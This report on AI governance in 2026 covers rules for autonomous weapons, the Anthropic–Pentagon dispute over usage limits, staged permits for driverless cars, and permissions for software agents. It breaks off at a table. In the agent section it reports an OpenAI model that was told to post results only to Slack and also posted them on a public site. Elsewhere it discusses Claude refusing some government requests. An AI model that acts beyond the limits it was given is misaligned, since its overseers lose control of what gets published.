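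The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end an attack. The weapon must have fail-safes that allow manual control, and it must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records would let investigators find out whether a mistaken strike came from the software, the operator or bad intelligence. The requirements might rule out a drone that flies beyond radio contact, depending on how the final text defines supervision.

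Writing the review into statute would also protect it from the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only non-statutory requirements. A later secretary could not drop it without an act of Congress. But if Congress copied the whole existing process into law, it might keep the deputy secretary's waiver too.

The draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could improve safety because near misses are much more common than deaths and reveal many of the same faults. If one battery's crew cancels a launch after its radar misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile, every other crew could learn of it the same week. Crews will report such events only if they don't expect to be punished, so the Pentagon would have to protect those who report.

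The draft prohibits AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft does not. This difference could matter in a crisis, when a president might have ten minutes to choose from options that software prepared. The president would legally make the decision, but would be in much the same position as an officer with a machine-made target list.

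The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The committee also wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with authority to run its own operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If the central office shrinks, the command that wants the weapons could end up doing much of the testing.

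None of this had become law by early December. The proposal for a new command is only in the Senate's version of the bill, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about it in the House. The Pentagon is going ahead anyway. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the Pentagon's own Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, and noted that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The Pentagon may therefore have a command to field autonomous weapons before there is a statute on how to review them.

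### Britain and the United Nations

The British Ministry of Defence has a broader policy. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024, covers the use of AI across the department. It therefore applies to a British AI program that proposes targets, even if a person selects the final target. The closest American equivalents are the responsible-AI tenets, which have less force than a directive.

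JSP 936 requires each major part of the department to name a senior officer responsible for ethical use of AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. This makes it harder for a risky program to escape review by falling outside a definition. But reviewers must deal with far more systems, most of them harmless, and may have less time for the few that could kill someone. The American directive reserves its most senior review for a small number of weapons. A combination of the two would apply light checks to all military AI and senior review to anything that selects or proposes human targets.

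Neither policy binds other countries. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement, and many states favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. But the group decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

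The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and urged governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. That deadline was always unlikely to be met. The experts discussing these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had until its review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement, which governments would still have had to negotiate into a treaty. Most governments want to go further than the convention's consensus rule allows. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations.

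Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, a problem that national reviews do not face. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs an operator to choose its target may look identical to one that selects targets autonomously, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to keep the same update ready. Limits on what outsiders can observe, such as how long an armed drone stays in the air or whether it operates over a city, would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy.

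## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

A company that supplies software to an army can write a contract that forbids some lawful uses. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may do this, first in negotiations and then in two courts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions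 but kept those two prohibitions.

### Reliability and oversight

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave two arguments against fully autonomous weapons, which operate without human involvement.

One of Anthropic's objections to fully autonomous weapons is that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough". This is a threshold that better models could meet. Suppose a drone's model picks the wrong target once in 20 engagements and soldiers do so once in 500. The drone fails today, but a later model that errs once in 5,000 would pass. Amodei accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to improve reliability. But his statement gave no error rate that would satisfy Anthropic, so the Pentagon could not have known when the limit would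 end.

His other argument is about oversight. The statement mentions it only briefly, saying that professional troops exercise critical judgment and that the guardrails for weapons that operate without them do not exist yet. According to the court, an essay he published in January went further and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The worry is that a leader who wants to use force unlawfully needs many soldiers to cooperate, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist, while an army of drones needs only the few people who control it.

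Improving the model does not address this worry, because a more accurate drone would also carry out unlawful orders more reliably. Institutional changes could address it, such as a law that requires several officials to authorise each use and lets Congress inspect the records.

The limit on surveillance also has less to do with AI's reliability than with what AI lets the government learn about people. Amodei pointed out in his statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He conceded that some of this may be legal, but only because the law has not caught up. Anthropic was therefore openly asking for a limit stricter than the law.

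### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. A supplier that forbids the use of a lawful weapon therefore overrules the responsible officials who approved it. The Pentagon also argues that letting every supplier do this would be impractical, because a drone may contain software from a dozen companies, and a commander would have to follow each company's rules on the use of force.

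The supplier's limits could also interfere with an operation. The argument in the only outside brief that supported the government on appeal, as summarised in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, is that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had explained at a December 2025 meeting how exceptions would work. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time for permission, which an officer with an anti-ship missile 22 seconds away can't do. Amodei later wrote on behalf of Anthropic that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that his two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

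Refusals by the model itself are a more serious problem than a phone call. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that favours the Pentagon, reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Tests before deployment would catch common refusals but could miss rare ones. Even a model that had answered 300 varied test requests without refusing might still refuse about 1% of the time, which would mean about ten refusals a day at a headquarters that makes 1,000 requests a day.

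The Pentagon's argument from accountability is weaker against Anthropic's claim about reliability. Nobody accuses a helicopter manufacturer of taking over military decisions when it states how much weight its aircraft can lift, because it knows the product best. Amodei made a similar point in a January email to the Pentagon, writing that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave and fail. But an AI company has no special knowledge of how a democracy should control its army or its surveillance, so the Pentagon's argument is much stronger on those questions. Anthropic can reply that a government should not be the only judge of whether it might abuse its own power. That is a good reason for Congress or the courts to set the limit, but a weaker reason to leave it to a company.

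### The break of 27 February

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it.

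Anthropic refused on 26 February. It complained that the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on the two limits (Fortune, 2026). Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting operations.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The ban went well beyond cancelling a contract, because a firm that sold boots to the Army could no longer have used Claude for its accounts.

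On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations under separate laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". The judge in California later found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic on 2 March as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and on using its models to direct autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible because the weapons clause it published applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons select and engage targets without an operator, so the clause adds a contractual promise but no limit stricter than the Pentagon's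 own rules. If the Pentagon relaxed those rules, the clause would weaken too.

OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its own technical safeguards. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the reported arrangement "safety theater". He later apologised for the message, which he had written within hours of the government's announcements. His criticism may have been unfair, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. OpenAI's safeguards protect the public very little unless they can block lawful requests, in which case they create the same uncertainty for a commander as Claude's refusals.

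### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because each law sends disputes to a different one.

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Was the label retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed a contract dispute |
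| Decision | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and stretched a law that Congress wrote with sabotage in mind.

Her ruling also examined the warning, in Michael's four-page risk memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but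 argued that it could not trust Anthropic to supply one honestly. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war.

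The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the decision of 25 September. The law covers the risk of someone sabotaging a product or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that, whatever its motive, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it, should mean something deceptive or subversive.

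The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court accepted that the California judge had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that the broader law it was applying did not require a bad motive. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February supports both readings, since he accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and also demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

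Neither court told the Pentagon to buy a product with limits it dislikes. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor, which Anthropic had never disputed. The courts were deciding how much the government may do beyond refusing to buy, and the appeals court allowed it to do much more than that. Lawyers in the National Law Review warn that a company able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a supply chain risk. The appeals court's reasoning about training could also apply to almost any frontier model, since developers train all of them to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary to protect national security.

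Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

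The Pentagon has not softened its position. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much broader than the two the California court found Anthropic had insisted on.

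### What is left of the power to withdraw

In June, before either court had issued a final ruling, the White House adopted the Pentagon's position as presidential policy. NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, provides for ending contracts with suppliers that impose limits like Anthropic's. It also bars suppliers from disabling systems the government has already deployed.

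The clause on contracts matters most to companies that have not yet signed. Anthropic could spend months exchanging drafts with the Pentagon, but a developer that now asks for a similar limit knows before talks begin that the policy is against it. The ban on disabling systems matters less to a developer in Anthropic's position, which already had no way to switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems. It would matter more to a company that runs its model on its own computers and could cut off the Pentagon's access in minutes.

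A developer can still decline to sell a model it considers unsafe, unless the government uses the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do. It can also stop supplying new versions. If Anthropic discovered in June that a model it had delivered in March sometimes confused two formats for map coordinates, it could take the public version offline the same day, as it did with Fable 5. But it could only warn the Pentagon about the military version and offer a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it.

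The Pentagon has good reason to decide for itself whether to suspend a faulty model, because losing the model during an operation could also get people killed. But the developer may understand the fault while the officials who can act on its warning are under pressure to keep the system running. A contract could reduce this danger without giving the supplier a veto. For example, it could require the supplier to report serious faults within a day, and a named official to decide within another day whether to suspend the model and explain why in writing. Since the supplier would disable nothing, this seems compatible with NSPM-11's ban.

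Refusing to sell can also be very expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion and could absorb that loss. A start-up that sells mainly to the armed forces probably could not, so it has a strong reason to accept "any lawful use" even if its engineers think the model isn't ready.

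## Self-driving vehicles: permits granted in stages

The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who may limit the use of an AI system, but in California the state sets the limits on driverless cars through permits and relaxes them in stages. Companies testing there have had to report crashes since 2014, so self-driving cars have a longer public record of staged release than any other high-stakes use of AI.

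### Where a car may drive

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a self-driving system may operate, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, started with a narrow one. In June 2022 it received California's first permit to charge for rides in driverless cars. TaxiPoint reported that the cars could carry paying passengers in San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and never in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or any hail, sleet or snow. Cruise had to submit a new passenger safety plan for approval if it wanted to expand the permitted hours, streets, speeds or weather in a way that affected the existing plan.

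Allowing cars to drive in new conditions is a form of rollout even if the number of cars stays the same. A car that has driven only at night has met very few children walking home from school, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave at 3 p.m. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published crash data only from cities with little or no snow, so the data can't show how its cars would handle a Minneapolis winter.

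### California's two sets of permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use the road, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether it may carry passengers.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests with a safety driver in the car | 50,000 miles before the next stage |
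| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with no driver in the car | Another 50,000 miles |
| Deployment | DMV | Commercial use | A safety case for hardware, software and operations |
| Pilot, with or without a driver | CPUC | Passengers, but no fares or shared rides | The DMV's rules for remote operators, if there is no driver |
| Deployment, with or without a driver | CPUC | Fares and shared rides | A passenger safety plan, if there is no driver |

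California approved the mileage rules on 28 April 2026 as part of the regulations described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage, and 200,000 of their total must be in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

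The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars may drive. This lets it move a company back one stage when suspending the whole service would be excessive. It can still revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the rules do not define the term.

A company can be at different stages with the two agencies. Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* (2026) names Nuro as one of five companies that may test empty cars under a DMV permit and carry passengers under a CPUC permit that requires a driver. Approval can also take months. CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing under its deployment rules on 14 August, 198 days after Waymo first submitted it, though Waymo had supplemented it in May.

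Fifty thousand driverless miles can reveal only a very bad car. According to Waymo, human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car exactly as dangerous as they are would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance. The formula for failure-free testing shows how far a car would have to drive to prove, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than those drivers:

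| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.011 | 275 million |

The mileage rule does screen out cars that are far from ready. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about three times per thousand miles, which would mean about 150 crashes in 50,000 miles. Testing each skill directly also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations without endangering the public. California's safety case could use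 such tests, since the mileage requirement proves little by itself.

### Waymo's timeline

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It started testing cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017, and the next year it became the first company with a California permit for driverless testing. The table gives the year its driverless service began in each area, followed by Waymo's own figures to June 2026:

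| Area | Service began | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2024 (limited) | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo carried passengers in San Francisco before it could charge them. It received its driverless pilot permit in November 2022 and permission to collect fares in August 2023, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Across all cities, its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025).

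Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in its first four areas by the end of 2025, according to company disclosures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It drove about 92 million more there by June 2026, or half a million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet covers the 100,000 miles California requires in about five hours.

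### The crash comparison

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The latter works out at about 3 crashes where average drivers would have had 58.

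The benchmark uses police crash records and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Later versions give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The benchmark also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

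Waymo's crash rate varies little from place to place, but the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentage reduction for each city therefore depends heavily on the human benchmark, which makes an outside check valuable.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The study used reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure.

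Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. At the national rate, average drivers would be involved in about 3 deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars were involved in only one, that would be two thirds fewer, but cars no safer than average would do at least that well about 20% of the time. Waymo also cites the rarity of deaths as its reason for not reporting them separately, and includes them among serious injuries. The mileage combines many versions of the software, so there is less evidence about the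 current version than about Waymo's cars overall.

### Empty cars and drunk drivers

A car with no driver, and often no passenger, has fewer people in it to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with a passenger on board and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the difference in severity. This qualification matters, but the study measured only how severe crashes were, not how often they occurred. Waymo also points out that airbags inflate even in an empty car, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell, by 82%.

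Counting empty miles also makes a per-mile crash rate overstate the safety benefit per trip. Suppose a Waymo car drives three miles empty to collect someone for a six-mile trip that they would otherwise have driven themselves. At the average rates above, the car's nine miles would still produce about 73% fewer injury crashes than the person driving six.

Another objection, from a Streetsblog USA headline, is that human drivers set a low bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance records offer a partial answer. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than people driving the newest cars, according to research summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. Those drivers have better equipment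 than average, but the group presumably still includes some drunk drivers.

These results also bear on RAND's estimate of the lives lost to delay. RAND doubted that self-driving cars could become very safe without wide use, but after 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year, Waymo has reached an injury level that RAND's stricter policies would have required. A company can evidently learn a great deal from a small fleet, which weakens the argument for selling everyone cars that are barely better than human drivers. The results do not justify keeping the cars off the road until they are excellent, because Waymo needed years of driving on public roads to reach this level.

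### School buses

Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash statistics because nobody has been hit yet. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The company finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its first investigation happened after the update. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out why the violations continued, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026).

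After each update, someone should check whether the particular error has stopped, even if total crashes remain low. California's new rules help a little because they let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its active fleet at the DMV's request.

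On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that it had seen video only up to the first stop and that nobody at Cruise had mentioned the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video, but connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees had decided to rely on the video and did not describe the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000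 criminal fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024.

Issuing permits in stages partly worked. The fault could affect only a few hundred cars, and the state withdrew them quickly while Waymo, which had its own permits and record, kept operating. No plausible mileage rule would have revealed the fault beforehand, because it appeared only when a person was trapped under a car.

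The weakness was that regulators depended on Cruise for the facts about a crash that might lead it to lose its permits. A rule that companies must hand over complete recordings within a day of any injury would have given the DMV better evidence than a video call. It might also have helped Cruise, which lost its permits partly because of what it failed to tell regulators.

### Tesla's wide release

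Tesla, by contrast, sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to ordinary drivers. It is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no supervision within their domain. IIHS warns that watching a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, a case of automation bias.

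A good argument for this approach is that the software would meet rare situations far sooner. If 3 million cars each drove ten miles a day with FSD, they would cover 30 million miles a day, about 60 times Waymo's total. But their crash rate would measure the driver and the software together. If drivers corrected 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the software alone could be a hundred times as dangerous as the crash record suggested. California's first stage also relies on people to correct the car, but they are test drivers doing a job, while Tesla relies on customers who may have bought the system in order to relax.

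NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In these crashes, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the step that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026).

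NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 into 58 reports of FSD running red lights or breaking other traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people (Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records that listed FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older system, as engaged. That does not prove the software caused them, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell. These numbers also do not show that FSD is worse than an unaided driver, because nobody has published a sound per-mile comparison. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's own analysis weak and misleading.

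Tesla also put a few driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit, opened the same day, of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards. US law generally lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) reports that Tesla sought no federal exemption, whereas the robotaxi company Zoox obtained one before it began commercial service in July. The regulator's examination of the Cybercab began after the cars had started carrying customers, though an audit is not a finding of fault.

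### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a stricter standard and a later start. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", as quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

The British standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who bring down the American average. If such drivers covered 10% of all miles but caused 40% of crashes, the rest would crash at two thirds of the average rate, and a car 20% safer than average would fail the standard. Nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to measure. British officials will probably have to rely on tests of how a car behaves in difficult situations, at least until they have enough evidence to estimate that rate.

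Ministers first hoped to see cars without safety drivers in 2026, but Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* (2025) reports that the transport ministry moved the start to the second half of 2027. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* still gives 2027. Parts of the law take effect earlier. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that companies will also face limits on marketing driver assistance as self-driving from 7 January 2027. Calling a system "Full Self-Driving" when it needs constant supervision can cause the confusion those limits are meant to prevent.

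If the cars are as safe as Waymo's appear to be, the delay will allow some injuries they would have prevented. But Britain can learn from American crashes while it waits.

### Where nobody counts the crashes

Driving suits staged release unusually well. Crashes are visible and companies must report them, miles driven measure use, and police records provide a human benchmark. If any of these were missing, the results would be hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving autonomous vehicles with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The monthly count rose very slightly while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but someone who looked only at the count could easily have mistaken the fleet's growth for an increase in danger.

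The public record is incomplete even for self-driving vehicles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless miles. It also warned that the present system could not monitor a large expansion. California now requires companies to report mileage, which should help within the state.

Most other high-stakes uses lack at least one of the three. An army knows how many targets its officers approved, but may never learn how many were wrong. A chatbot company can count conversations, but a user who becomes more isolated does not report it, and it is unclear which people the company should compare its users with. Starting small would still limit the harm from a fault in these uses, but it would not give anyone a good reason to move to the next stage, because a trial with no reported harm might mean that the system is safe or that the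 harm was not recorded.

A regulator could make counting harms part of the permit. Before the first stage, it would have to define a reportable harm, choose a measure of use and require access to the original records. For a hospital's triage software, it could use the number of patients per thousand assessed whose condition worsened after the software gave them a low priority, and compare that rate with the hospital's figures from the year before.

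## Software agents: permissions, incidents and pauses

Harm is easier to count with software agents than with most high-stakes systems, because a developer can log every command an agent gives. But logging doesn't restore deleted files or recall sent emails, so developers and users also have to decide in advance which actions an agent may take without asking. A good basis for that decision is how easily someone could undo the action.

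### What makes an action hard to reverse

Many of an agent's actions are hard to reverse when undoing them depends on someone the user doesn't control. A company can usually recover a mistaken payment from a regular supplier, but not from a fraudster. The user can't remove an email from a stranger's inbox, and the stranger may act on it before a correction arrives. If an agent attacks another organisation's computers, its user can't repair the damage, because the victim has to work out what the agent accessed or changed. Reversing a deletion depends instead on having a backup that the agent can't reach.

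Publishing is hard to reverse because readers make copies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI had told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model also posted them to a public website where people were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The leak did little harm because it contained only a training technique, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained patients' records.

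### Four levels of permission

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up 40,000 old files on its shared drive. Its permissions could follow reversibility like this:

| Permission | When it applies | Example from the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
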